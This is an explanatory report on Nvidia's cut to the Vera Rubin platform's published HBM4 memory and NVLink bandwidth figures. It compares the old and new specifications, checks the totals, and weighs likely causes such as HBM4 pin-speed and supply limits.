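# Nvidia's cut to the memory and interconnect bandwidth of Vera Rubin: what changed, why, and how to judge its effect

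## What Vera Rubin is and what its bandwidth figures measure

Vera Rubin is Nvidia's current hardware platform for training and running large AI models, and the successor to Blackwell. It consists of the Rubin GPU, which does most of the arithmetic, the Vera CPU, a general-purpose processor that supplies the GPU with data and instructions, and the switches, network adapters and racks that join them into one system. The system's speed depends partly on how many calculations its GPUs can do per second and partly on bandwidth, the rate at which data reaches them.

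At the end of October 2026, the hardware press reported that Nvidia had lowered two of its published bandwidth figures for Vera Rubin (e.g. Amir, 2026, *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*). Nvidia's current specification page lists memory bandwidth at 19.2 terabytes per second (TB/s) per GPU, down from 22, and the bandwidth of NVLink, the link between GPUs, at 3.0 TB/s, down from 3.6. The peak compute figures are unchanged. How much this matters to a buyer depends on what the two figures measure and which workloads need that bandwidth.

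### The parts of the platform

Nvidia counts each package as one Rubin GPU. *Vera Rubin*, an analysis by Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a package with two compute dies (each about as large as chipmaking equipment can print in one exposure), eight stacks of memory, and separate small chips for the connections to the CPU and to other GPUs. The memory is HBM4, the fourth full generation of high-bandwidth memory. Each stack of memory chips sits right beside the compute dies, close enough to connect to them through thousands of very short wires. A stack holds 36 gigabytes (GB), so a full GPU has 288 GB.

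Nvidia rates the package at 50 petaflops (50 quadrillion operations per second) for inference, the running of a finished model, and at 35 petaflops for training. Both ratings are for NVFP4, Nvidia's compact four-bit number format. The 35-petaflop rating applies to data of any kind. To get near 50, the GPU skips zeros in the data as they pass through, so the gain depends on how many zeros there are. Chu and colleagues report that many engineers doubt the method will work well.

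Nvidia has changed what it counts as one GPU. At its 2025 GTC conference it counted each compute die as a GPU and called the rack NVL144. In late December 2025 it went back to counting packages and renamed the same rack NVL72. A per-GPU figure in a 2025 forecast may therefore refer to a single die, which is half of what Nvidia now counts as a GPU.

In *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, Nvidia's own technical account, Aubrey describes how the chips are combined into larger systems. Two Rubin GPUs and one Vera CPU form a superchip. Each compute tray has two superchips, and 18 trays hold the 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs of the Vera Rubin NVL72, the rack-scale system that is Nvidia's main product in this generation. The rack's 36 NVLink switch chips connect every GPU to every other at the same speed, so software can treat all 72 as one large accelerator. Nvidia also offers a standard cluster of eight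 NVL72 systems, with 576 GPUs.

The smaller option is the HGX Rubin NVL8, a board with eight Rubin GPUs for a more conventional server. Buyers can pair it with a Vera CPU or, according to Nvidia's HGX page, with the x86 processors that most data centres already run. NVIDIA's *DGX Rubin NVL8* describes the company's own complete server of this type, which has two Intel Xeon processors and draws about 24 kilowatts. There is also an NVL4, with four GPUs and two Vera CPUs, mainly for scientific computing.

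### From announcement to delivery

Nvidia advertised early figures for Rubin at GTC 2025 and launched the platform at the CES trade show in January 2026. By then, all the chips were back from the factory and engineers were bringing up the first systems in Nvidia's laboratories, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Launches Next-Generation Rubin AI Compute Platform at CES 2026* (2026). ServeTheHome expected the production ramp to begin in the second half of the year.

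Nvidia itself used the word "production" earlier and repeatedly. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, used it at CES. In a press release of 16 March, Nvidia (2026) announced seven chips in full production, one more than at the launch. On 1 June, in Taipei, it said that Vera Rubin was ramping into full production and that production shipments would start in the autumn. *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* (2026), from the trade site GamesBeat, reported this third announcement with a dry "again".

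Some customers still had hardware before the autumn. In July Nvidia listed racks running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius. CoreWeave, which rents out AI hardware, was the first AI cloud to get an NVL72 running and validate it, after months of joint engineering with Nvidia. By late November Nvidia said the platform was in full production and manufacturers were shipping systems.

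The specifications did not become final on any of these dates. Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet, from the same month as the third production announcement, still had a footnote saying that the information was preliminary and that all values were "up to and subject to change". The 22 and 3.6 TB/s in its tables were therefore targets.

### What each bandwidth figure counts

Data in a Rubin system travels over several kinds of path, and Nvidia does not count them all in the same way.

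The shortest path runs from the HBM4 stacks to the compute dies. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a GPU can move over it, reads and writes together. The data lines of a stack carry traffic one way at a time, so there are no two directions to add up, and a GPU that only reads can in principle spend the whole figure on reading. Each HBM4 stack has an interface 2,048 bits wide, which means 2,048 data lines, twice as many as a stack of the HBM3e memory in Blackwell. Pin speed is the number of bits that each line carries per second, in gigabits per second (Gb/s). Memory bandwidth follows by multiplication, with a division by 8 to turn bits into bytes:

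memory bandwidth (GB/s) = stacks × 2,048 × pin speed (Gb/s) ÷ 8

For a full Rubin GPU, which has eight stacks, the formula gives 8 × 2,048 × 10 ÷ 8 = 20,480 GB/s, or about 20.5 TB/s, at a round pin speed of 10 Gb/s. The HBM4 standard fixes the width of the interface, so only the pin speed or the number of stacks can change the result. With eight stacks, each 0.1 Gb/s of pin speed adds about 0.2 TB/s. Real programs get less than this maximum because memory chips need some of their time to refresh their contents and to switch between reading and writing.

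A second pool of memory, up to 1.5 TB per CPU, sits next to the Vera CPU. It is much larger than the GPU's own memory and much slower. The GPUs reach it over a link called NVLink-C2C, which Nvidia quotes at 1.8 TB/s, counting both directions. Nvidia's total for the whole rack is 65 TB/s, about 36 times 1.8 TB/s, so it evidently counts one link per superchip, shared by two GPUs.

GPUs exchange data over NVLink 6. Aubrey marks its bandwidth as bidirectional, so the 3.6 TB/s in the launch specification meant that a GPU could send 1.8 TB/s and receive 1.8 TB/s at the same time. The rack total in the June datasheet, 260 TB/s, is 72 GPUs × 3.6 TB/s, rounded. That total includes each byte sent between GPUs twice, once when it leaves and once when it arrives, so at most 130 TB of data could cross the rack per second.

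Data travels between racks over the scale-out network rather than NVLink. This network runs on Ethernet or on InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers. Aubrey gives its bandwidth in bits rather than bytes and in one direction, as 1.6 terabits per second (Tb/s) per GPU, which is 0.2 TB/s each way. Nvidia's June datasheet listed 28.8 TB/s for an NVL72, which matches 72 GPUs only if both directions are counted. The same row lists 0.4 TB/s for the NVL4. The notes to Nvidia's performance charts give each of that system's four GPUs 800 Gb/s, so its total matches only if one direction is counted. A buyer therefore has to recalculate the figures in this row before comparing systems. The current specification page gives a higher network figure than before and marks it as bidirectional in a footnote.

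These figures are usually compared with those of Blackwell, which has 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 1.8 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth per GPU. The table lists Rubin's launch figures beside Blackwell's and converts Rubin's to a common measure, the amount of data one GPU can receive per second.

| Path, per GPU | Blackwell | Rubin at launch | Most a Rubin GPU could take in per second |
|---|---|---|---|
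| HBM memory | 8 TB/s | 22 TB/s | 22 TB |
| NVLink (both directions) | 1.8 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s | 1.8 TB |
| Scale-out network (one direction) | 800 Gb/s | 1.6 Tb/s | 0.2 TB |

At the launch figures, a Rubin GPU could read its own memory about twelve times as fast as it could receive data from the rest of its rack, and about 110 times as fast as from another rack. Engineers therefore try to keep data close to the GPU that will use it. Nvidia promised 2.75 times the memory bandwidth of Blackwell and twice the NVLink bandwidth. It promised no more memory capacity than Blackwell Ultra, the later version of Blackwell, which already had 288 GB per GPU. Rubin's GPU memory therefore improved on Blackwell Ultra's only in speed, and the revision reduced that gain.

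### Prefill, decode and the limits on speed

A language model processes text as tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. It answers a prompt in two phases that use the hardware very differently.

In prefill, the model processes the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the GPU can process them together. It fetches a portion of the model's weights (the numbers set during training) from memory once and applies them to thousands of tokens before it needs the next portion, so it does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it fetches.

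In decode the model writes its output one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the GPU fetches the weights again, along with the KV cache. This cache stores sets of numbers (keys and values) that the model computes in each layer as it processes a token and uses again for later tokens. Without the cache, the system would have to recompute them for the whole text at every step. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, and every user has a separate one. Chu and colleagues point out that with long documents and many users at once, it outgrows the GPU's own memory, and operators then move parts of it to the CPU's memory or to storage.

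The time a GPU needs for the arithmetic in a step is the number of operations divided by its compute rate. The time it needs to move the data is the number of bytes divided by the memory bandwidth. The GPU does both at once, so the longer time roughly determines how long the step takes. If the arithmetic takes longer, the work is compute-limited and faster memory hardly helps. If moving the data takes longer, the work is bandwidth-limited and part of the GPU's arithmetic capacity goes unused.

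Prefill is usually limited by compute and decode by bandwidth, so Nvidia designed an accelerator for prefill, Rubin CPX. According to Chu and colleagues, Nvidia originally planned to give it cheaper, slower memory than HBM, reasoning that prefill leaves much of HBM's bandwidth idle. They add that prefill still needs some bandwidth, and that Nvidia later explored versions with HBM, partly because ordinary memory had become expensive.

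At 8 TB/s, a Blackwell Ultra GPU needs 36 milliseconds to read all 288 GB of its memory once. If every decode step required a full read, the GPU could run at most about 28 steps per second, however fast its arithmetic. Real steps usually read less. Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised sub-networks (the experts), so a step for a single user reads only a fraction of the weights.

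Operators also reduce the effect of the bandwidth limit by batching, which means decoding for many users in the same step. One reading of the weights then serves all of them, so total output rises. But batching does not reduce the time needed to read each user's cache, and each step takes longer, so every user receives fewer tokens per second. This rate per user is called interactivity, and operators routinely trade it against total output. With a large enough batch and short texts, decode can become compute-limited.

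Memory capacity is easy to confuse with bandwidth, but a GPU can have plenty of one and be short of the other. According to Jon Peddie Research's *Rubin makes inference a rack problem*, capacity lets a GPU hold a larger model and longer texts and serve more users, while bandwidth speeds up decode.

NVLink bandwidth can also limit speed, because the largest models do not fit on one GPU. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts sit on different GPUs, and each token has to travel to its experts and back in layer after layer. If those transfers take longer than the calculations they feed, faster arithmetic or memory will not help much. In *Vera Rubin NVL72*, a January 2026 comparison with Blackwell Ultra, chuanli11 expected Rubin's extra NVLink and network bandwidth to matter most for these models and for other large jobs that have to run across many GPUs. Training is one such job. It processes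 many tokens at once, as prefill does, but its GPUs must also keep combining their results, over NVLink inside a rack and over the scale-out network between racks.

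## Comparing the old and new specifications

Nvidia cut the memory bandwidth of each Rubin GPU by 12.7% and its NVLink bandwidth by 16.7%. It raised the bandwidth of the scale-out network by 12.5% and did not change the GPU's memory capacity or compute ratings. The specifications of the superchip and the NVL72 rack changed accordingly. The eight-GPU board, the HGX Rubin NVL8, now also has less memory and lower compute ratings for training.

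The old values in the table come from Nvidia's June datasheet. Most of them date back at least to the GTC conference in March, when Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years* reproduced Nvidia's table with the same memory, NVLink and compute figures. The new values for the GPU, superchip and rack come from Nvidia's current specification page. The NVL8's new memory and link figures come from ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026), a Russian report on a comparison by ServeTheHome. The board's compute ratings come from Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026).

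| | Rubin GPU | Superchip (2 GPUs) | NVL72 (72 GPUs) | HGX Rubin NVL8 (8 GPUs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 capacity | 288 GB, unchanged | 576 GB, unchanged | 20.7 TB, unchanged | 2.3 → 2.0 TB (−13.0%) |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 22 → 19.2 (−12.7%) | 44 → 38.5 (−12.5%) | 1,580 → 1,400 (−11.4%) | 176 → 130 (−26.1%) |
| NVLink bandwidth, TB/s | 3.6 → 3.0 (−16.7%) | 7.2 → 6.0 (−16.7%) | 260 → 216 (−16.9%) | 28.8 → 24 (−16.7%) |
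| Scale-out network, TB/s | 0.4 → 0.45 (+12.5%) | 0.8 → 0.9 (+12.5%) | 28.8 → 32.4 (+12.5%) | 1.6 → 1.8 (+12.5%) |
| NVFP4 inference, petaflops | 50, unchanged | 100, unchanged | 3,600, unchanged | 400, unchanged |
| NVFP4 training, petaflops | 35, unchanged | 70, unchanged | 2,520, unchanged | 280 → 270 (−3.6%) |
| FP8 training, petaflops | 17.5, unchanged | 35, unchanged | 1,260, unchanged | 140 → 130 (−7.1%) |

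FP8 is an eight-bit number format, which the GPU processes at half the speed of NVFP4.

Rubin still has much more memory and NVLink bandwidth than Blackwell, but the increases are smaller than Nvidia promised. Memory bandwidth per GPU is now 2.4 times Blackwell's instead of 2.75 times, and NVLink bandwidth is 1.67 times Blackwell's instead of twice.

### What stayed the same

A full Rubin GPU keeps its 288 GB of memory and its NVFP4 ratings of 50 and 35 petaflops. Nvidia lists 12 chips in the package in both specifications, so all eight HBM4 stacks remain, and the full GPU's lower memory bandwidth must come from a lower pin speed.

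Some of the other differences are smaller than they look. Nvidia now writes "up to" before the amount of CPU memory, which HardverFokusz.hu's *Módosultak az NVIDIA Vera Rubin specifikációi* (2026) lists as a change, but a footnote on the June datasheet already applied those words to every value. The current page also has no row for INT8, arithmetic on eight-bit whole numbers, but ServerNews still gives the June figure of 250 trillion operations per second.

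Nvidia also kept its headline comparisons with Blackwell. On the current page, as in June, it promises ten times as many tokens per megawatt, a tenth of the cost per token, and training with a quarter of the GPUs. The chart notes list the models and some settings, such as text lengths, but not the memory bandwidth Nvidia assumed, so the unchanged claims are not evidence that the lower bandwidth makes no difference.

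### Checking the totals

A system's total should equal the per-GPU figure times the number of GPUs. This quick check shows which differences in the table are real.

Under the old specification, the NVL72's total memory bandwidth was 72 × 22 = 1,584 TB/s, which Nvidia printed as 1,580. Under the new one, it is 72 × 19.2 = 1,382 TB/s, which Nvidia prints as 1,400. Nvidia rounded the old total to the nearest ten and the new one, apparently, to the nearest hundred. This difference in rounding is the only reason the rack seems to lose 11.4% of its bandwidth when each GPU loses 12.7%. Dividing 1,400 by 72 gives 19.4 TB/s per GPU, which is more than Nvidia specifies, so 1,382 is the better figure for calculations.

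The superchip's total is also slightly off, since Nvidia lists 38.5 but twice 19.2 is 38.4. The unrounded figure for one GPU is probably a little above 19.2. A value of 19.24, for example, would produce both numbers. The new NVLink rack total is exact (72 × 3.0 = 216), but Nvidia had rounded the old one up from 259.2 to 260. Measured from the unrounded total, the reduction for the rack is 16.7%, the same as for a single GPU.

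The rack and NVL8 figures in the network row may not be comparable, because Nvidia does not always count both directions. The rack's total matches 72 GPUs at 0.45 TB/s each. At that rate, the NVL8's eight GPUs would have 3.6 TB/s, but its listed figure is half that. Either each NVL8 GPU gets half as much network bandwidth as a rack GPU, or Nvidia counts only one direction for the NVL8. The old figures differ by the same factor, so the increase is 12.5% either way.

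Most of the reported increase in the NVL4's network bandwidth probably comes from a change in counting. According to HardverFokusz.hu, the bandwidth was 0.4 TB/s in June and is now 1 TB/s, an increase of 150%. But the June figure counted only one direction. Counting both would have given 0.8 TB/s, and 12.5% more than that is 0.9 TB/s, which rounds to 1.

### The eight-GPU board

The NVL8 board now has 130 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 2.0 TB of memory, while eight full Rubin GPUs would have 154 TB/s (8 × 19.2) and 2.3 TB. Slower memory alone does not explain the difference. Nexithon Technologies infers from the capacity, about 250 GB per GPU, that each GPU on this board has seven memory stacks instead of eight.

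The capacity figure would be weak evidence by itself. Nvidia's HGX page lists 2.1 TB of memory for the previous board, the HGX B300, although eight Blackwell Ultra GPUs with 288 GB each would have 2.3 TB. Nvidia evidently doesn't always state the full installed amount, and it could have changed how it counts memory for the NVL8 as well. But a change in counting would have left the bandwidth at about 154 TB/s. Seven stacks at the new speed give 16.8 TB/s per GPU and 134 TB/s for the board, which rounds to 130. Seven stacks of 36 GB also give the right capacity, 2.02 TB, so the inference looks sound.

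Each memory stack is 12.7% slower, and each GPU has one fewer stack. Together these changes cut the board's memory bandwidth from 176 to 134 TB/s, a loss of 23.6%. The 26% figure comes from rounding 134 down to 130. In June Nvidia advertised the NVL8 as having three times the memory bandwidth of the HGX B200, its first Blackwell board. The actual ratio was 2.75, and it is now about 2.

The lower training ratings also apply only to the NVL8. PCWPlus.hu's *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* reports that the training figures for the eight-GPU board fell by 4 to 7%. Nvidia's current page lists the same training ratings as in June for the single GPU, the superchip and the rack. Quoting the range without mentioning the board would wrongly suggest a general reduction in Rubin's compute, which would be much more serious for anyone planning to train models.

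Even the range of 4 to 7% may be partly due to rounding. In every other column of the table, the FP8 rating is exactly half the NVFP4 rating, but the NVL8's new ratings are 130 petaflops for FP8 and 270 for NVFP4. If Nvidia rounded both to the nearest ten and the ratio still holds, the true NVFP4 rating is between 265 and 270 petaflops, and both ratings would have fallen by the same 4 to 5%.

A missing memory stack would not lower a peak compute rating, so something else about these GPUs must have changed. A lower clock speed could explain it, but that should also have reduced the inference rating, which is still 400 petaflops. Nvidia may have rounded the inference rating more coarsely, which would hide a small decrease. A buyer comparing the NVL8 with the NVL72 can no longer assume that both contain the same GPU, even though Nvidia calls both GPUs Rubin.

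### How the change became known

Nvidia did not announce the new figures; reports of them appeared in several countries on 26 October. *Für Vera Rubin* (Schilling, 2026), on the German site Hardwareluxx, reported that Nvidia had reduced its targets for HBM4 speed and NVLink. The Polish article *NVIDIA musi spuścić z tonu. Vera Rubin nie spełni wcześniejszych zapowiedzi* (Banasiak, 2026) said that the platform would fall short of earlier announcements. HardverFokusz.hu drew on the Chinese site IT Home to compare Nvidia's documents from June and October, and this comparison already included the larger reductions for the NVL8.

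Nvidia then explained the changes to Wccftech, a hardware news site. Nexithon Technologies dates the statement to 29 October, and it cannot have come later because TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026) reported the company's response before dawn in Brazil that day. Amir's article for TechRadar followed on 31 October, and its summary line said Nvidia had "quietly edited" the specifications. ServeTheHome had published its comparison of the old and new tables by 3 November, when ServerNews reported on it.

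It is less clear when Nvidia changed its pages. Nexithon Technologies dates the edits to September, while HardverFokusz.hu refers to documents published in October. A saved copy of Nvidia's HGX page from 19 June has the old figures, and a saved copy of its NVL72 page from 27 October has the new ones, under the words "Available Now". The edit could have been online for weeks before anyone wrote about it.

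Nvidia's August presentation of the Rubin GPU at Hot Chips, an annual conference on chip design, had already suggested a lower memory figure. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes a slide with totals for a 100-megawatt data centre: 2 zettaflops (2 million petaflops) for inference, 1.4 zettaflops for training, 11 petabytes of HBM4 and 800 petabytes per second of memory bandwidth. At 50 petaflops per GPU for inference and 35 for training, both compute totals correspond to 40,000 GPUs, the number Nvidia's current page gives for a site of this size. The bandwidth total therefore works out to 20 TB/s per GPU. At 22 TB/s, it would have been 880 petabytes per second.

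The slide suggests that Nvidia had already lowered the figure, but its numbers are too coarse to prove it. Eleven petabytes of memory is enough for only about 38,200 GPUs, which would have a total bandwidth of 840 petabytes per second at 22 TB/s. That rounds to 800, as does the total of 768 petabytes per second for 40,000 GPUs at 19.2 TB/s, and Nvidia's current page still lists 800. Another slide from the same talk listed NVLink at 3.6 TB/s per GPU, so Nvidia was certainly still presenting the old NVLink figure in August.

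The page for Nvidia's own eight-GPU server, the DGX Rubin NVL8, is better evidence for an intermediate figure. It listed 160 TB/s of memory bandwidth, or 20 TB/s per GPU, while Nvidia's HGX page listed 176 TB/s for the same number of GPUs. The DGX page still listed the old capacity of 2.3 TB, so its bandwidth figure was not for the seven-stack version. SemiAnalysis had also expected the first shipments to be closer to 20 TB/s than to 22. Nvidia probably used about 20 TB/s in some of its material before it settled on 19.2, but the DGX figure is undated, so it doesn't show when.

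In mid-November, Nexithon Technologies found that Nvidia's pages still contradicted each other in at least one place. Nvidia's NVLink page may still show the old figures. It has listed 3,600 GB/s per GPU and 260 TB/s per rack, with a note that the specifications are preliminary. A figure from an Nvidia page is safe to use only after the reader has checked for that note and compared the figure with the current table.

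### Nvidia's explanation

Nexithon Technologies quotes Nvidia as telling Wccftech that the figures published during development were "preliminary architectural targets" and that the final specifications reflect "what the system sustains at qualified, volume production". Nvidia added that the revision did not affect the results outside testers had published, because those benchmarks were run on production hardware.

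The old documents support the first part of this. The old HGX page and the June datasheet both had a footnote marking the specifications as "preliminary", so Nvidia did not lower a figure it had presented as final. The current HGX page has no such footnote for its hardware specifications.

ServerNews calculates that 19.2 TB/s corresponds to eight stacks running at 9.375 Gb/s per pin, so the new figure, like the old one, is the theoretical maximum of the memory interface. Nvidia presumably uses "sustains" to mean that production systems can hold this pin speed reliably. Buyers who already allowed for the gap between theoretical and usable bandwidth should apply the same allowance to the lower figure.

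The explanation also doesn't fit every change equally well. Engineers can set a target for pin speed and then miss it when they test chips in volume. But the number of memory stacks on a GPU is a design choice, so using one fewer on the NVL8 was a change to the product. The footnote may still have allowed Nvidia to revise the capacity, but "what the system sustains" hardly describes that reduction.

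Critics objected mainly to how Nvidia made the change. It replaced the numbers without an announcement, and the current page does not mention the earlier ones. The timing made this worse because Nvidia said at the end of May that its system builders, including Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro, were already in "full-scale production" of Vera Rubin. Customers with early hardware could measure its bandwidth themselves, but everyone else had to rely on published figures that Nvidia still described as provisional.

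The footnote was also easy to miss. Mujtaba's article from GTC includes the full table and the phrase "up to 22 TB/s" but omits the warning that the values were preliminary. Readers who took their figures from the press would have had little reason to treat 22 TB/s as a target. Nexithon Technologies says that buyers sized their orders on the GTC figures and that many still quote them, though it names no buyers.

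The label reasonably answers the charge that Nvidia misstated a final specification, but it does little to justify Nvidia's silence about the change. Nvidia could easily have added a dated note to the page, which would have spared customers the work of comparing old copies. Its statement also gives no reason for the shortfall. PCWPlus.hu notes that Nvidia did not say whether difficulties in making or obtaining HBM4 were behind the lower figures.

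## Why the memory bandwidth fell

Nvidia has not explained why it lowered Rubin's memory bandwidth. The most likely reason is that its suppliers could not make enough HBM4 stacks that ran reliably at the speed it wanted. Nvidia had set an ambitious speed, raising its bandwidth target by more than two-thirds in ten months. The final figure is below the last target but still far above the first.

### How the target moved

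Nvidia's first figure for Rubin's memory bandwidth, given at the GTC conference in March 2025, was 13 TB/s. The market research firm TrendForce described this as an increase from 8 TB/s, with the same 288 GB of memory as Blackwell Ultra. Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints* says the figure rose to 20.5 TB/s in September 2025 and 22 TB/s at CES in January 2026. The 13 TB/s figure is comparable with the later ones because it went with 288 GB, the memory of a whole package, although Nvidia was then counting each compute die as a GPU.

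The capacity never changed, so the number of stacks presumably stayed at eight, and Nvidia could raise the bandwidth only by raising the pin speed. The table shows the pin speed each target requires with eight stacks and compares it with the HBM4 standard from JEDEC, which sets memory standards. Nexithon Technologies gives the standard's baseline as 8 Gb/s per pin.

| Date | Memory bandwidth per GPU | Pin speed | Compared with the 8 Gb/s standard |
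|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 13 TB/s | 6.3 Gb/s | −21% |
| September 2025 | 20.5 TB/s | 10.0 Gb/s | +25% |
| January 2026 | 22 TB/s | 10.7 Gb/s | +34% |
| Final specification | 19.2 TB/s | 9.4 Gb/s | +17% |

At the standard speed, a Rubin GPU would have 16.4 TB/s. The original plan of 13 TB/s therefore required nothing unusual from the memory makers, but the January target required pins a third faster than the standard. Buyers who planned around 13 TB/s in early 2025 are getting 48% more bandwidth than they expected, and only those who planned around figures from September 2025 or later are getting less.

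Most accounts attribute the increases to competition with AMD. Chu and colleagues write that Nvidia asked the memory makers for much faster pins to catch up with AMD's next accelerator. Zuhair, in *NVIDIA Is Feeling the Heat From AMD’s Instinct MI455X AI Chips*, gives the same reason and calls the upgrades unusual. Windows Report lists the AMD accelerator at 19.6 TB/s. Its 432 GB of memory would be twelve stacks of 36 GB, which can reach that bandwidth at 6.4 Gb/s per pin. With eight stacks, Nvidia needed 9.6 Gb/s per pin to match it and more to exceed it.

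TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%* reported in January that Nvidia had first asked its suppliers for 9 Gb/s and later for 10 to 11 Gb/s. If that is right, the final speed is slightly higher than Nvidia's original request, and the suppliers fell short of only the later one.

### What makes a fast pin difficult

The base die is the chip at the bottom of each HBM4 stack. It collects data from the memory layers and sends them out over 2,048 data lines, which run a few millimetres through the package to matching circuits on a compute die. At 8 Gb/s per line, each bit lasts 125 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). At the January target it would have lasted 93, and at the final speed it lasts 107. In that time, the voltage on the line has to change and settle, and the circuit at the other end has to read it.

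Shorter bits are more vulnerable to electrical disturbances. Thousands of lines run side by side, and a voltage change on one slightly disturbs its neighbours. The supply voltage also dips when many lines switch at once. Both disturbances last just as long when the bits are shorter, so they take up a larger share of each bit's time, and above some speed the receiver starts to misread bits.

The base die needs transistors that can switch this fast. Memory factories traditionally optimise their transistors for holding charge without leaking rather than for switching quickly, so memory makers have been moving the base die to the kind of process used for processors. A maker whose base die is too slow has to redesign the chip and test it again, which takes months.

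Heat makes this harder. Faster pins use more power in the base die, which sits under the whole memory stack, and the stack is next to the compute dies, the hottest part of the package. Memory cells lose their charge faster when hot, so they need refreshing more often. A stack that passes at high speed on a test bench may therefore fail inside a working GPU.

Finally, stacks vary in how fast they can run. Some run reliably at 11 Gb/s and others only at 9.5, so the share that passes depends on the speed the buyer requires. Suppose, for illustration, that a supplier's stacks average 10.5 Gb/s, with a standard deviation of 0.6. About 35% of them would reach the January target of 10.7 Gb/s, and about 97% would reach 9.4. Lowering the speed by 13% almost triples the number of usable stacks in this example. The real distribution is a trade secret, but a small change in the required speed can have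 a large effect on supply when that speed is near the limit of the manufacturing process.

### The early reports

Months before Nvidia changed its specifications, Tom's Hardware covered a report that Nvidia's higher requirements had forced all three major HBM suppliers to redesign their HBM4, delaying mass production by at least a quarter. Another possible reason for the delay was that Nvidia wanted to keep selling Blackwell for longer. Nvidia disputed the delay and told the site that its memory partners "remain on track" for production shipments in the second half of the year, but did not address whether the suppliers had changed their designs.

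The most specific warning came from Chu and colleagues on 25 February 2026, seven weeks after the launch. They wrote that the memory suppliers were struggling to meet Nvidia's requirements and that the first shipments would probably have closer to 20 TB/s (about 9.8 Gb/s per pin) than to 22. The final figure is 4% lower than their estimate. Their estimate was for initial shipments, which suggests they thought later ones might be faster. Nvidia has instead made the lower speed the specification and has not mentioned a faster version.

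Several other outlets then reported a reduction to about 20 TB/s, but not all of them were independent of SemiAnalysis, so their articles are not all separate confirmations. Windows Report, for example, took the new figure from the hardware site TechPowerUp and the suppliers' shares from SemiAnalysis.

Nexithon Technologies cites a different pair of numbers from TechPowerUp, a drop in the target from 11.7 to 9.6 Gb/s. With eight stacks, 11.7 Gb/s would give 24 TB/s, which is more than Nvidia ever advertised. Nvidia may have asked suppliers to demonstrate that speed as a safety margin over the speed it meant to use. At 9.6 Gb/s, the total is 19.7 TB/s, which is close to the final specification.

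The October figures show that at least the rumours about memory speed were correct. Wccftech, in an earlier article about the first shipments planned for July, had concluded that the rumours of design and specification changes were either untrue or out of date, because Nvidia had reportedly finalised the production version of its servers. But Nvidia can lower the memory speed without changing any hardware, so a finished server design is little evidence that the speed will stay the same.

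The 160 TB/s on Nvidia's page for its own eight-GPU server probably reflects the September 2025 target and is not another early sign of the cut. At that target of 20.5 TB/s per GPU, eight GPUs would have 164 TB/s, which rounds to 160. A saved copy of the page dates from February 2026, so Nvidia may have failed to update it when it raised the target in January.

### Who makes the memory

Only three companies make HBM in large volumes: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Before Nvidia buys a new type of stack, it tests samples on their own and in working GPUs, a process called qualification. A supplier that mass-produces HBM4 can't sell it for Rubin unless its stacks qualify.

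In February, Chu and colleagues considered Micron well behind SK hynix and Samsung and believed it was "effectively out of the picture" for Rubin's HBM4. Windows Report, citing SemiAnalysis, said SK hynix would supply about 70% of the HBM4 for the NVL72 and Samsung about 30%. Micron would instead supply the LPDDR5X, the slower memory attached to the Vera CPU.

That account of Micron is now out of date, or at least disputed. According to Wccftech, Micron has announced volume production of HBM4 for Rubin, with 2.8 TB/s per stack. That is about 10.9 Gb/s per pin, and eight such stacks would give a GPU 22.4 TB/s, slightly more than Nvidia's January target. We can't infer from volume production how many stacks Nvidia is buying, so Micron's share could still be small. But the 70/30 split leaves Micron no share at all, so forecasters of the HBM market should no longer treat it as settled.

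If Micron can make stacks that run at 10.9 Gb/s, the January target was physically achievable, and Nvidia's problem would have been getting enough stacks that fast. Nvidia sells the Rubin GPU with a single specification, whoever made the memory, so it has to choose a speed that stacks from all its main suppliers can sustain. If SK hynix really supplies around 70% of the memory, Nvidia could hardly choose a speed that most SK hynix stacks miss, even if every stack from Samsung and Micron reached it. None of the companies has published figures that show whose stacks are slowest.

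Nvidia also could not easily reject slow memory stacks. Nexithon Technologies reports that SK hynix has more than twice as many HBM orders as it can fill and has effectively sold out its memory production through 2029. Nvidia might therefore be unable to replace the stacks it rejected, and every eight it could not replace would mean one fewer GPU.

### Weighing the possible causes

Under the memory explanation, either the suppliers failed to deliver what Nvidia had ordered, or Nvidia could have had fewer GPUs at 22 TB/s but preferred more at 19.2 TB/s. These are hard to tell apart in practice, because both start from a shortage of fast stacks and differ mainly in how severe it was. Preferring more GPUs would make commercial sense, because customers are waiting for hardware and a GPU with 13% less memory bandwidth still has the same peak compute.

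A fault on Nvidia's side is also possible. Each data line has a circuit at both ends, and Jon Peddie Research notes that Rubin has a new memory controller, the part of the GPU that manages traffic to and from the stacks. If the controller, or the wiring between it and the stacks, becomes unreliable above 9.4 Gb/s, faster memory would not help. Micron's announced speed fits this explanation rather well. Nvidia's statement that the new figures reflect what "the system" sustains also fits, although Nvidia might have chosen those words to avoid criticising its suppliers.

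Wccftech's article on Rubin and its successor, Rubin Ultra, says that a two-part heat spreader (the metal lid on the package that carries heat away from the chips) warped beyond the allowed limits once volume production began. It also says that the material between the standard Rubin GPU and its cooling was unstable, so Nvidia would replace it. Warping can strain the tiny joints between chips, and poor cooling raises the temperature of the memory. Either could plausibly reduce the speed a memory stack can sustain, but neither Wccftech nor, apparently, anyone else has linked these problems to the memory bandwidth.

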